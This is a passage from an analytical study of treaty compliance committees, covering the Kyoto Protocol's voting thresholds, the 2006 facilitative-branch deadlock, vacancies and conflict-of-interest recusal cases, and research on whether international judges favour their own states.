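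A decision passes when at least three-quarters of the yes and no votes are yes votes, so it needs at least three yes votes for every no vote.

A decision needs at least three yes votes for every no vote. In a full branch of ten, any three members can therefore block a decision, because only seven members remain to cast the nine yes votes needed. Two opponents can block it only if at least three of the other eight members abstain, and one opponent can block it only if fewer than three members vote yes.

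The enforcement branch has an additional rule. A decision also needs a majority of the Annex I members who vote, and a majority of the non-Annex I members who vote. (Wiser describes this double majority as applying to both branches, but the adopted text confines it to enforcement.)

Suppose that Norland is an Annex I party and that all ten members vote on whether it has missed its emissions target. The six non-Annex I members and two of the four Annex I members vote yes. The eight-to-two result satisfies the three-quarters rule, but the finding fails because it also needs a majority of the Annex I members, who split two to two.

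Two non-Annex I members could not block a finding by themselves, because the other four would still form a majority of the six. Three of them could, but any three members of the branch can already do that. When everyone votes, the double majority therefore only adds the possibility of two Annex I members blocking a finding together. A finding needs at least eight yes votes, including at least three from Annex I members.

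Absences make the rule more powerful. If two of the four Annex I members are absent and are not replaced, the branch still has its quorum of eight. If the remaining two disagree, one of them can block a finding that the other seven members support. The protection for non-Annex I members matters only if several of them abstain. For example, if four abstain and the other two split, a decision supported by all four Annex I members passes the three-quarters test by five votes to one but fails because it lacks a non-Annex I majority.

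The drafting history suggests that the voting rule compensated Annex I parties for the seat formula. The general voting clause in the 2000 draft required only a three-quarters majority, and that figure was still in brackets. By the resumed climate conference of 2001, where developing countries won on seats, the text the UNFCCC published had added a second requirement to the three-quarters majority. Wiser thought this double majority should reassure Annex I parties who feared unfair or politically motivated decisions.

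A voting rule that groups votes by where members come from is much harder to reconcile with service in a personal capacity than regional seats are. Supporters of regional seats can say that they only want a mix of experience, but that aim doesn't justify the voting rule, which makes sense only if governments expect a member's origin to predict her vote.

The Paris committee can also decide by a three-quarters majority as a last resort, but it does not count the votes of any category of members separately. If all twelve members vote, a decision needs nine votes, so four members can block it. The Western European and Others Group and the Eastern European Group have four seats between them, so the developed countries kept much of their protection, provided those four members vote together.

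In the enforcement branch, a blocked decision normally helps the country under review, because no finding is made against it. Once the branch has found that a country missed its emissions target, a similar threshold works against the country. Wiser explains that if the country appeals, the conference of the parties can overturn the decision only by a three-quarters majority.

### The deadlock of 2006

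The facilitative branch had to apply these rules within months of its first meeting. The stakes were minimal because the case concerned late paperwork and the branch could only advise and assist.

Annex I parties had to send the secretariat a report on their climate policies, known as a national communication, by 1 January 2006. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2006), the committee received a submission on 26 May from South Africa, acting as chair of the G77 and China. The secretariat forwarded it to 15 parties on 31 May, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. The same day, the committee's officers assigned the submission to the facilitative branch, which had three weeks to decide whether to take it up.

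The branch met in Bonn on 20 June. UNFCCC's *Report on the Meeting* (2006) lists three of the ten members as absent, leaving at most seven when the quorum was eight. All three absentees held Latin American or non-Annex I seats. Without a quorum, the members could discuss the case but could not decide it or elect a replacement for the vice-chair, who had just resigned. All ten members took part in an electronic vote the next day.

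UNFCCC's *Report to the Compliance Committee on the deliberations in the facilitative branch* (2006) reproduces two opposing drafts that the branch considered. Under the first, the branch would take up the failure to submit national communications, offer each country advice and finish in September. Under the second, it would reject the submission on three grounds: South Africa had filed on behalf of a group, although the procedure referred only to a party; it had not clearly named the countries it was complaining about; and it had supplied no supporting information. The second draft expressly left open the option for any party to correct these faults and file again.

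The members also voted separately on Latvia and Slovenia, whose reports had since arrived. Latvia's report had reached the secretariat on 25 May, the day before the committee received South Africa's submission.

| Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the case | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Failed |
| Do not proceed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 | Failed |
| Drop the case against Latvia | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Adopted |
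| Drop the case against Slovenia | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Adopted |

The two abstentions decided the outcome for Latvia and Slovenia. Only eight members voted yes or no, so six yes votes were enough, and there were seven. If both abstainers had voted no, only 70 per cent of the votes would have been in favour, and the proposals would have failed. They would also have failed if the rule had required three-quarters of all ten members. In either case, the branch would have been unable to drop complaints about reports the secretariat had already received.

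On the proposal to proceed, the abstentions made no difference. With four members opposed, it needed twelve yes votes in a branch of ten.

The published record names the ten people who voted but not how each of them voted. Only four held seats for Annex I parties, Western Europe and Others, or Eastern Europe, and the proposal not to proceed received five votes, so at least one member from a developing-country seat must have supported it. The deadlock was therefore not strictly between rich and poor countries, despite who had complained about whom. Any developing-country member who supported the proposal may simply have agreed that the submission was badly drafted.

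The rules required a three-quarters majority either to open a case or to refuse one, but had no provision for a vote in which neither side reached it. No seat formula could have closed this gap. When the three weeks ended, the cases against the other 13 countries had been neither opened nor refused. The branch reported this to the full committee, which included it in its annual report, and no party ever filed a corrected complaint.

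A default rule would have avoided this deadlock. The rules could have provided that a case proceeds unless three-quarters vote to stop it, or that it lapses unless three-quarters vote to continue. Negotiators would have argued over which default to adopt, because the choice determines whether a blocking minority can keep a complaint going or end it. A lower threshold for opening a case would also have helped, because taking up a complaint does not prejudge the finding.

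The enforcement branch had the stricter voting rule but got much more done. Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, counts eight countries whose cases it had decided, including Greece, Canada, Croatia and Ukraine. A strict voting rule alone therefore does not stop a committee from reaching decisions. How cases reach the committee probably matters more. Bulgaria's case, for example, began with a report by expert reviewers that gave members a definite problem and evidence for it, whereas South Africa's submission led to an argument about procedure.

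The facilitative branch never became very active. Oberthür and Lefeber (2012), in *Das System der Erfüllungskontrolle des Kyoto-Protokolls*, call the failure to mobilise it the main weakness of the compliance system. Both had served in the enforcement branch, so they knew the system well but may have favoured their own branch.

Huggins found that the expert review teams had taken over much of the work of helping countries to comply. Their ad hoc diplomacy raised doubts about how reliable and consistent the process was. She would have limited the teams to more technical and procedural tasks and left the rest to the branch. The 2006 vote alone can't explain this shift, but it shows that when a carefully balanced body cannot decide, its work may pass to people who were not chosen for balance.

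### Empty seats

Reserving seats for regions has no effect while those seats are vacant. Two of the ten members of the facilitative branch resigned in the weeks before the 2006 vote. Wojtek Galinski left the Eastern European seat on 12 May, and Ian Fry, who was also vice-chair, left the small island seat on 5 June. Only the conference of the parties could elect replacements, and it did not meet until November.

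The Kyoto parties had prepared for this by electing an alternate for every member. The alternates for Eastern Europe and the small islands, Valeriy Sedyakin and Héctor Conde Almeida, took over and voted in June. Without them, the branch would have had eight members left, and one absence would have left it without a quorum. Each alternate comes from the same group as the member, so a resignation doesn't change the regional balance.

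An alternate can fill in for an absent member only by attending the meeting. In a branch of ten, three absences without replacements block all decisions at a meeting, just as three no votes would. A government that pays for a member's travel can therefore weaken a committee by not buying a ticket. In its first annual report, the committee asked for travel funding for all members and alternates, expressly to maintain their independence. It also wanted business class for journeys of nine hours or more, to help it reach a quorum at short notice. The extra cost for 2007 would have been about $325,000. Donors had so far paid $50,000 of the $697,160 that the committee's voluntary budget required.

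In September 2006, the committee also approved rules that let an alternate replace a member for only part of a meeting and allow the committee to take decisions electronically. These rules are simple to apply and would have given the committee a better chance of reaching a decision at its June meeting.

Vacancies still arise because the regional groups are slow to nominate. In July 2025, the UNFCCC chart listed one Annex I seat in the enforcement branch as empty. Four of that branch's nine sitting members and three members of the facilitative branch were staying on after their terms because nobody had elected successors. Sedyakin was again listed as the Eastern European alternate, 19 years after the vote on South Africa's complaint, and was also waiting for a successor.

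By then the Kyoto committee had little left to do, which may explain some of the neglect. But Eastern European nominations were also missing on several other climate bodies. The Eastern European group includes both Russia and Ukraine, and their war probably made it harder to agree on candidates. A conference that relies on regional groups for nominations has no obvious remedy when a group is divided. Letting members stay on keeps the committee working, but it extends terms that the parties deliberately limited.

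A resignation can also show which government considers a seat its own. Jonathan Davis of the United States left the Paris committee on 18 February 2025. The seat belonged to the Western Europe and Others group, but the United States nominated the successor, Christina Voigt of Norway, on 29 May after consulting the group. Nominating someone of another nationality fits rather well with the idea that members serve in a personal capacity. The procedure fits less well, because a member who represents no government should not leave a vacancy for their own government to fill.

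### The cost to expertise

Besides qualifications for each member, the Kyoto procedure calls for a balance of scientific, technical, economic and legal skills across the facilitative branch. But each group nominates its own candidates, and no group is responsible for the balance. If every group reasonably nominated its best environmental lawyer, the branch would have ten lawyers and no one able to check an emissions inventory.

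Regional shares also limit how many members can come from any one part of the world. If the four best inventory specialists are Western European, a Kyoto branch can take at most three of them, one in the regional seat and two in the Annex I seats. The loss is small for most environmental treaties, because a group of 50 states can surely find one or two competent people. It would be larger in a field such as advanced AI, where far fewer countries have the specialists.

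Regional groups can make the loss worse by rotating a seat. The Standing Committee on Finance, a climate body made up of state representatives, is an extreme case. The Asia-Pacific group split one two-year term between China and South Korea. For South Korea's year, the group named one person, replaced them with a second in January 2025 and a third in February, then sent a fourth to that month's meeting. Treaty committees whose members are elected by name for three or four years mostly avoid this turnover.

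A committee can make up for missing skills by consulting outsiders. Both Kyoto branches may seek expert advice, and the review teams supply much of the technical work. This works well enough when members have a specific question, such as whether an emissions estimate uses the right method, but they still need enough knowledge among them to know what to ask.

It would help more if each regional group nominated two or three candidates with different backgrounds for every seat, and the conference then chose the combination that covered the necessary fields. The regional shares would stay the same, but each group would have to accept that governments from other regions might pass over its favourite.

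## Conflicts of interest and recusal

A committee member has a conflict of interest when she has a tie that could improperly influence her judgement in a case, or could reasonably seem to. The usual remedy is recusal, which means that the member withdraws from that case, by choice or because others require it, but stays on the committee for other cases.

Negotiators have often left the details of conflict-of-interest rules to the committees. The Basel committee's terms of reference contain no rule on conflicts, and the parties to the Paris Agreement left the subject to their committee's rules of procedure. The Aarhus committee agreed at its first meeting, in 2003, that "normal principles" of conflict of interest would apply, but spelled out only a few, according to UNFCCC's 2010 comparison of such rules.

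### Actual, apparent and potential conflicts

The most detailed definitions in that comparison come from the Stockholm Convention, which restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. They apply to its review committee, a scientific body rather than a compliance committee. Its members are government-designated experts who assess chemicals that parties want to restrict, so a manufacturer may have a lot of money at stake.

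An expert has an actual conflict if she, her partner or the administrative unit that employs her has a financial or other interest that "could unduly influence" her position on the subject. A conflict is apparent if the interest would not necessarily influence her but could lead others to question her objectivity. A conflict is potential if a reasonable person could be unsure whether to report the interest.

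If the committee is reviewing a flame retardant, an expert whose husband owns shares in the manufacturer has an actual conflict. If the shareholder is her oldest friend, the conflict is probably only apparent. If the manufacturer paid for a conference she attended six years ago, she may not know whether anyone would care, and that doubt makes the conflict potential. The last category is useful because it encourages experts to report doubtful ties and let others assess them.

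The Stockholm parties also listed examples, including any paid or unpaid job, consultancy, directorship or other position held within the past four years in a company with an interest in the subject. Experts must disclose such activities every year and may not act as paid intermediaries for anyone dealing with the committee.

The definition's reference to the expert's employer would have the most far-reaching effect on a compliance committee. The usual rules did not cover Vera Holm, whose ministry was negotiating a power line with Norland. Under the Stockholm definition she would arguably have an actual conflict, because the unit that employs her has an interest that could influence her. A compliance committee that adopted this wording would have to excuse members who are officials rather often, because ministries deal with many countries at once.

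The parties to the Montreal Protocol chose a narrower test for their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. A panel member has a conflict only if an interest "would influence" her work. Colleagues can usually judge whether a tie could sway someone, but they can hardly know whether it would, and they may be reluctant to say that it would. The parties partly made up for this by asking members to disclose a wide range of interests, such as having advised a government on carrying out the protocol or helped to develop that government's policy for a meeting. The secretariat posts the disclosures on its website, where outsiders can assess them.

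### Which ties count

People who know a treaty well have often worked for, advised or negotiated against the governments that appear before the committee. This is a more common difficulty than commercial interests, which are the main worry in a chemicals review but matter less in most compliance cases because the committee is judging a government rather than a product.

Committees differ in how strictly they limit members' paid advisory work. Under the Human Rights Committee's guidelines, members should not act as experts, consultants or counsel for any government in a matter that might come before the committee. The Aarhus committee agreed in 2007 that a member could help with training and similar work as an individual without creating a conflict, but that a member who had helped to draft a law might have one if the committee later reviewed that law. This less strict approach suits a committee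 whose members need other income and whose field has few specialists, but the committee may discover a conflict only when a case arrives.

The committee was stricter about casual advice. In 2003, members agreed to refer anyone who asked them for it to the secretariat or the website, because a person who received a private opinion could file a complaint soon afterwards.

The chair's past employment raised a possible conflict of interest in 2007, when a Danish man complained that the authorities had refused to hear his appeals against a town's decision to cull rooks. He said that Danish law did not comply with the European directive on wild birds. The committee's chair, Veit Koester, had been a civil servant in the Danish Forest and Nature Agency and had worked on implementing the directive. Koester told the committee that he did not consider this a conflict, and it accepted his statement.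 He nevertheless asked the vice-chair, Svitlana Kravchenko, to lead the discussion "to avoid any possible misconceptions", according to UNECE's *Report of the Compliance Committee on its eighteenth meeting* (2008).

This was a generous result. A complainant who thinks officials have misapplied a directive might reasonably object to a judge who used to be one of those officials. Giving up the chair reduced Koester's control over the discussion, but did not address any attachment he may have had to his old agency's view of the law. The committee had at least heard about the tie at the start.

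In a small field, committee members can hardly avoid knowing some of the people involved in a case, and the Aarhus committee has mostly tolerated this. In 2009 a member reported that she knew a complainant's representative and had worked with them several years before, but the committee saw no conflict. Another member knew people on both sides of a case, and both sides said they did not object to his taking part. Asking them was sensible because it gave the people with the most to lose from a biased member a chance to object before the committee began its work.

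### Judging one's own country

Treaty bodies differ most clearly on whether members may judge their own countries. Most of the positions below come from the UNFCCC's September 2010 comparison, but the Kyoto entry reflects the 2022 rules.

| Body | May a member help to decide a case about their own country? |
|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | No |
| London Protocol compliance group | No, if that country nominated the member |
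| Montreal Protocol committee | No, although the country may join the discussion in some cases |
| Kyoto Protocol committee | The rules contain no explicit bar |
| Aarhus Convention committee | Yes, unless another tie creates a conflict |
| Basel Convention committee | Yes, but the member may withdraw |
| International Court of Justice | Yes, and the opposing state may appoint a judge |

Members of the Human Rights Committee do not take part in examining their own country's report or drafting conclusions about it. They also do not discuss, formally or informally, complaints by individuals against that country. The guidelines explain that only a few of the states bound by the treaty can have a national on the committee at any one time, and those states should not get, or seem to get, better treatment than the others. The committee on discrimination against women has the same practice. The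 committee on children's rights took a milder position, stressing that it was desirable for members not to join discussions of their own governments' reports.

The London Protocol group bases recusal on which country nominated a member, rather than on the member's nationality. The two countries are usually the same, but the United States nominated Christina Voigt, a Norwegian, to the Paris committee. A nationality rule would keep her out of Norwegian cases, and a nomination rule would keep her out of American ones. A member could feel loyal to either country, so a careful rule would cover both.

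The Aarhus committee decided that being a citizen of the state under review "would not in itself be considered as a conflict of interest" (UNECE, *Report of the Compliance Committee*, 2005). This is consistent with members serving in a personal capacity. A ban on nationals would exclude a minister's former adviser, but it would also exclude a law professor who has spent years suing her own government, even though she is unlikely to protect it and can read its statutes in the original language.

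The Aarhus approach requires members to examine each colleague's ties one by one, which is awkward, and a complainant who loses may always suspect a member who is a citizen of the country under review. A flat rule excluding members from cases about their own country avoids both problems. The committee also loses little by excluding them, because the government under review can explain its own law at the hearing. On balance the flat rule seems better, at least where a committee has enough other members to decide the case. It doesn't deal with members from close allies or rivals, who may have just as strong a preference about the outcome.

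The Kyoto Protocol's rules do not settle whether a member may take part in a case about her own country. UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011), a technical paper that governments requested, noted that no rule explicitly disqualified her and suggested that such a case could create a conflict or the perception of one. The 2022 version of the conflict rule still does not mention nationality, so the answer depends on how members interpret a general duty to avoid "real or apparent" conflicts.

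Conflicts of interest were hardest for the Basel committee, some of whose members felt torn between their governments and their duty of objectivity. The committee responded that members could withdraw from a matter because of a "potential" conflict. This gives a conscientious member a respectable reason to withdraw, but it does not let the other members exclude someone who wants to stay, and the member most determined to protect their government is the least likely to withdraw.

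### Judges chosen by the parties

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, adds judges instead of removing them when a judge shares a party's nationality. Under Article 31 of its Statute, a judge who is a national of one of the parties keeps the right to sit. If the opposing state has no judge of its own nationality, it may choose a judge ad hoc, who takes part in that case on equal terms with the others. If neither state has a national among the Court's fifteen judges, each may choose a judge ad hoc.

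The Court's Statute bars judges from cases in which they previously acted as counsel or in another capacity. Under the Court's rules, a president who is a national of one of the parties gives up the chair for that case, much as Koester did. The drafters apparently thought that balancing the two sides could address concerns about nationality but not about a judge's earlier work on the same case.

A judge ad hoc can make sure colleagues understand a state's argument, and governments may find it easier to accept the Court's jurisdiction if they know someone they trust will be on the bench. Both advantages would appeal to a government facing a compliance committee. But the arrangement depends on having two opposed states. Most compliance cases involve only the party under review, so a member it appointed would have no counterpart.

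The voting rules would make this worse. The Court decides by simple majority, so two extra judges on opposite sides cancel out. A Kyoto branch needs a three-quarters majority, so three of its ten members can block a decision. If Norland could appoint an eleventh member, three votes would still be enough to block, because eight out of eleven is less than three-quarters. Norland would then need to persuade only two of the regular members.

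### Recusal step by step

A member of the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch could have a conflict of interest if, for example, they had advised a country's energy ministry two years before the branch took up a case about that country. The rest of this section draws mainly on the UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022).

Before he took his seat, Renner signed a written oath to be impartial, to keep confidential information secret even after leaving, to disclose any possible conflict of interest immediately, and to stay out of the work on any matter he disclosed. Other committees use simpler declarations. Members of the Human Rights Committee promise in an open meeting to serve "impartially and conscientiously", but this declaration does not specify how to report a conflict of interest.

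Renner discloses his tie to the Executive Secretary, who heads the climate secretariat. The Executive Secretary notifies the bureau, which consists of the chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches, and the bureau tells the full committee that Renner will not take part. Under the oath, disclosing the tie commits him to withdraw, so nobody decides whether it is serious enough. At the Aarhus and London committees, a member discloses the tie and the other members make that decision.

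The Kyoto method is quick and spares colleagues an embarrassing discussion, but a member who formally reports even a trivial tie has to give up the case. A member who is unsure has a reason to ask the bureau's opinion quietly instead, which leaves the country under review unaware that anyone had a doubt.

If Renner does not disclose a conflict of interest, any party to the protocol can send the Executive Secretary evidence of it. The rule does not give NGOs or members of the public the same right. It sets no deadline, but in 2010 the committee said a party should object as soon as it has the relevant facts, and no later than the hearing.

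After an objection, Renner may still withdraw. If he does not, the full committee, with members of both branches, considers the evidence, gives him a chance to reply and may excuse him from the case. If he has committed a "material violation" of his duties, the committee can suspend him, but only the conference of the parties can end his membership.

Colleagues are well placed to judge whether an old consultancy matters, but they may be too lenient with Renner because they have to keep working with him. Under the Stockholm Convention, the parties make the decision. The secretariat first discusses the conflict with the expert and, where appropriate, with the government that chose her. The bureau can then recommend that the conference suspend her from the committee's work. This procedure strains relations among experts less than relations between experts and governments, but it can be slow.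 It would also be dangerous in a compliance committee, where governments could use it to remove a member whose findings they disliked.

Committees differ on what a recused member may still do. The Aarhus committee treats the member as an observer from the outset, so she can attend the open session but not join the formal discussion or the drafting. The London and Cartagena rules exclude a member only while the committee draws up and adopts its recommendation. Read strictly, they would let a member with a conflict argue the party's case in the earlier discussion and leave just before drafting begins.

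Under the Kyoto oath, Renner must refrain from "participating in the work" on the matter. The 2011 technical paper asked governments to clarify whether this covers every stage, and gave a good reason why it should. Members have to seek consensus, so they influence one another from the first discussion onwards, and a persuasive member has usually had his influence by the time they vote.

**Replacement.** Renner's alternate takes his place. Alternates can always attend and speak, but they vote only when standing in for the member. Because they can influence a finding without voting, the oath and the conflict rule apply to them too.

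A recused member who is not replaced counts as absent for the quorum of eight. Only eight people, the minimum, took part in adopting the branch's last decision on Croatia, in February 2012, and two of them were alternates. A committee that struggles to assemble a quorum has an incentive to define conflicts narrowly.

The committee must note its decisions on conflicts in its annual report. Every finding also lists the members who discussed and adopted it, so the country concerned can check whether someone with a known tie was involved.

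### Croatia and the Finnish delegate

Croatia's dispute with the Kyoto committee was over how to calculate its emissions target, which depended on how much it had emitted in the base year, 1990. At the 2006 climate conference in Nairobi, the parties to the UN climate convention allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to its 1990 figure. If this addition also counted under the Kyoto Protocol, Croatia could emit about 16.6 million tonnes more over the five years from 2008 to 2012. The European Union stated in Nairobi that the addition did not count under the Protocol.

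Finland held the EU presidency at the time, and Tuomas Kuokkanen was a member of the Finnish delegation. By 2009 he was also an alternate member of the Kyoto enforcement branch, which had to decide the point on which the EU had taken a position. UNFCCC's *Background information on the evidence from a Party* (2010) describes his role. He took part in the discussions that led the branch to open the case in September, and he helped draft its preliminary finding against Croatia at a meeting in Bangkok in October. He did not vote on either because Sebastian Oberthür, the member whose alternate he was, voted. He was absent in November when the branch prepared its final decision, and did not vote on it.

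Kuokkanen was among those who informally raised his possible conflict of interest with the secretariat and the bureau in Bangkok, according to the UNFCCC's *Evidence from a Party which may indicate a conflict of interest* (2010). The bureau concluded that negotiating for a delegation with a position on the matter was not a conflict. Since nobody had made a formal disclosure, the recusal procedure never started.

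Croatia objected in late December 2009, about a month after it lost. It appealed in January, arguing that the person who had opposed its claim in Nairobi had then helped write the finding against it. The background paper confirms that Kuokkanen was in the delegation but does not identify him as the EU's speaker.

The full committee took up the objection in June 2010. Its members had voted electronically on whether to hold that meeting in private, but too few took part for a quorum, so the committee discussed the member's alleged conflict in public and over the internet. Kuokkanen had written in March that he had broken no rule and saw no need to withdraw. At the meeting, he addressed the members in person.

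UNFCCC's annual report on the committee records the answer that members reached in September. They said that belonging to a delegation at the climate talks is not in itself a conflict of interest, although it could become one in some circumstances. They also said that Croatia should have objected when it received the decision to open the case, since it knew the relevant facts by then, and that Kuokkanen had voted on neither the preliminary finding nor the final decision. The committee saw no need to consider his position further before the conference dealt with the appeal, so it did not rule on whether he had a conflict in this case.

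The criticism of Croatia's timing is persuasive. If a government can withhold an objection until it sees the result, it gets two chances to win, and the committee loses the opportunity to replace the member easily. The bureau's informal handling of the question was also a weakness. The conflict rule did not require the bureau to tell Croatia that members had discussed the matter in Bangkok. If it had told Croatia, Croatia would have had to object at once or accept Kuokkanen's presence.

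The point about voting is weaker. In November the branch confirmed the preliminary finding in its entirety, so conclusions that Kuokkanen had helped to draft ended up in the final decision even though he was absent from the last meeting. There is no evidence, however, that he changed the outcome. The branch's reasoning, which any lawyer can assess without knowing who wrote it, was that the convention and the protocol have separate governing conferences and that a decision of one does not automatically bind the other.

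In a 2011 technical paper, the secretariat suggested that governments consider whether a member has a conflict of interest if he has expressed a view on a country's obligations during negotiations, or belonged to another country's delegation that did so. This addressed Croatia's complaint more directly than the committee had. It is also a much better test than delegation membership alone, because most delegates to the climate talks have never said anything about Croatia's base year and, as the secretariat acknowledged, small countries may have no qualified candidates outside their delegations.

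Croatia's environment minister wrote in July 2011 that the country was withdrawing its appeal, according to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011). The conference ended its consideration of the matter that December, so governments never had to choose a test. Croatia then accepted the expert reviewers' figures, and in February 2012 the branch restored Croatia's right to use the protocol's carbon-trading schemes, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012).

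The affair made the committee worry that its members could be held personally liable. It asked governments to give them legal immunity, partly to protect them from lawsuits over alleged conflicts of interest.

### The United Kingdom and the observer's wife

When the Aarhus committee heard two complaints about the United Kingdom in 2009, an observer made a statement about them. Nobody had told the people present that he was the husband of a committee member. The British government later alleged that the member had a conflict of interest.

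The member did not think an observer's public remark created a conflict, but she offered to withdraw because the British objection had called the committee's procedures and reputation into question. Her colleagues met without her and drafted a statement that she should not help prepare the findings on the two complaints or, as an extra precaution, on a third. They read the draft out at the next meeting and invited comments from the government, the complainants and observers.

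The government asked whether she had already taken part in any closed discussion. She had briefly joined an initial exchange about the substance of the two cases. The committee described that discussion as very preliminary and said it could not reasonably "taint" the later findings. The government disagreed and said the incident had tainted any findings in all three cases. The committee kept to its view and attached both statements to the report of the meeting.

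The United Kingdom objected earlier than Croatia, before the committee had drafted its findings. Recusal at that stage still had a practical effect because the remaining members could do nearly all the work themselves. The government remained dissatisfied, although it got most of what it could have expected. Recusal can protect a finding from later influence, but not from conversations that have already taken place.

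The appearance of bias here came mainly from the member's failure to disclose that the speaker was her husband. His remarks were public, and any member could have disregarded them, but a reasonable observer would have disliked learning afterwards that his wife was one of the members deciding the case. If she had announced the relationship before he spoke, the government could have objected immediately, and she could have left before the closed discussion began.

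A member's recusal may answer a complaint about that member, but not one about the whole committee. In 2003, for example, Israel accused the UN committee on racial discrimination of making a "highly politicized" decision on Israel's family reunification rules. The committee rejected the accusation.

### A nomination from Georgia

A member of the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee withdrew from a case against Georgia in 2010 because the Georgian government had proposed him for the committee on pollution registers while the complaint was pending. He had done nothing to create this conflict, and he disclosed it to his colleagues. They confirmed that they had not deliberated on the case's findings since the nomination, so the conflict had not affected the findings.

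A declaration that members sign once, on taking office, would have missed this tie, and even annual declarations like those of the Stockholm experts could have come too late. The continuing duty to report new ties worked here because the member acted on it quickly. He was also right about the appearance of bias. A nomination for an unpaid post is a modest favour, but a complainant who lost to Georgia would have had good reason to wonder whether it had influenced the decision.

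Quick withdrawal could allow a government to remove a member it fears from its case by nominating her for another post. Nothing suggests that Georgia intended this. A committee could reduce the risk by expecting members to decline nominations from a government whose case is pending.

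## Whether members favour their own states

Recusal rules are based on the assumption that a member's ties can influence her vote. Researchers can test this assumption wherever a body publishes its members' votes, but they must first define bias.

A member is biased towards a state if she sides with it more often than her colleagues do in the same cases, after allowing for how lenient she is in general. Suppose a body lets members hear cases against their own states, and a member from Westmark has heard ten cases against Westmark. She voted for Westmark in 90 per cent of them and her colleagues did so in 50 per cent, a gap of 40 points. In cases against other countries, she sided with the state 60 per cent of the time and her colleagues 50 per cent, a gap of 10 points. Ten points of the first gap therefore reflect her general leniency, and the other 30 are bias. The same calculation can measure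 bias towards Westmark's allies or countries of similar wealth.

Suppose a member from Westmark votes for Westmark more often than her colleagues do in the same cases. The strength of Westmark's cases cannot explain the difference, because her colleagues heard those cases too. But the comparison does not show why she votes this way. She may be loyal to Westmark, hoping for a promotion, or trained by the same professors as Westmark's lawyers. She may also be right and her colleagues wrong, if she is the only one who understands the statute.

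Compliance committees supply very little data for measuring own-state bias. The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had ten members and dealt with eight countries, so one vote per member on each country would give only 80 votes. Most committees look for consensus and draft in private, and when the facilitative branch did vote, in 2006, the record gave totals without names. Rules that keep members out of their own countries' cases also remove the votes that would reveal this bias. The useful evidence comes from courts and other bodies that vote more often and more openly.

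### Judges and the states that appoint them

The International Court of Justice has attracted the most study. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) analysed its judges' votes in cases from 1946 to 2004 and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. According to Shikhelman's (2023) literature review in *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds*, Posner and de Figueiredo also found a preference for states with similar political regimes and some evidence of a preference based on language and religion.

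Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, repeated the analysis on cases from 2005 to 2016. Judges again favoured their home or appointing states, as well as states that shared their language, which contradicted the study's starting assumption that only the law influenced them. Since the second study used new cases, chance is a poor explanation for the own-state result.

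Judges can show some of this bias without being disloyal to the Court. A state that appoints a judge ad hoc will naturally look for a lawyer who already agrees with it. Her vote then reflects how the state selected her, rather than any pressure on her afterwards. Own-state votes also have a limited effect on the outcome when each side has a judge.

No rule balances the preferences for states of similar wealth or language in the same way, but these preferences are easier to explain without assuming bias. Countries that share a language often share a legal tradition, so a French-speaking judge who agrees with a French-speaking government may be applying what she learned at law school.

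More recent work also finds political divisions. In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) placed judges on a scale according to how often they voted together in the Court's non-unanimous decisions up to January 2023. The judges divided along much the same lines as their home states did on a similar scale based on UN General Assembly votes. *Birds of a Feather*, a dissertation on the Court's votes from 1946 to 2015, reports that judges also vote closely with colleagues from their home states' regional or military partners. Earlier researchers had concluded that such alignments had no effect.

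These claims differ slightly from Posner and de Figueiredo's. Two judges may vote together simply because they read treaties the same way, without favouring either party. Dyevre's method also leaves out unanimous votes, so it shows how judges split when they disagree but not how often they disagree.

The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more mixed. Each member state nominates one judge, and individuals bring most of the cases. According to Shikhelman's review, Erik Voeten's 2008 study, *The Impartiality of International Judges*, found that the court's judges, like those in The Hague, tended to favour their own states. However, judges from former socialist countries were more likely to vote against their own states, and significantly less likely to support other former socialist states. The study found no evidence of geopolitical bias.

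A small study of the International Criminal Court supports the same conclusion. Panels with more African judges were more likely to rule against the defendants, all of whom were African. The data were very limited, but a committee that worries only about members protecting their home region could miss members who are unusually hard on that region.

Legal culture is one possible explanation for the pattern in Strasbourg. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Voeten used judges' dissents to study a related question. The judges differed mainly in how far they wanted the court to extend its reach, and neither their legal cultures nor their home countries' human rights records accounted for the differences. This weakens the legal-culture explanation but does not rule it out, since a judge can be cautious in general and still make an exception for her own government.

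An experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the researcher can hold the case constant. Puig and Strezhnev ran one on international arbitration in 2017 and, according to Shikhelman's review, found a bias in favour of the appointing side. This gives some reason to think that being chosen by a party affects a decision-maker's judgement, apart from parties' skill at choosing sympathetic people.

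A change at the European Court also comes close to testing whether job security affects how judges treat their own states. Until 2010 judges could seek another term if their governments supported them, but since then they have served a single term. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, examined the judges' separate opinions before and after the change. Judges on non-renewable terms wrote more opinions, and more of these criticised their own states while fewer defended them. They also more often used their opinions to advise their governments on how to carry out judgments.

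That result supports the case for single terms on compliance committees, but it comes from comparing two periods, and the judges and the disputes they heard changed along with the rule. It also concerns what judges wrote, which could change without affecting who won.

### The Human Rights Committee

The UN Human Rights Committee resembles a compliance committee more closely than any court does. Its 18 members serve in a personal capacity, and it cannot enforce its conclusions. When individuals complain against a state, members may publish separate opinions, so outsiders can see who disagreed.

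Shikhelman's 2023 paper, which became Shikhelman (2025), in *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds*, covers all 571 decisions on the merits that the committee issued between 1997 and 2013, with an average of 14.6 votes per decision and 8,317 in total. Only 16 per cent of votes favoured the state, meaning that the member found no violation at all.

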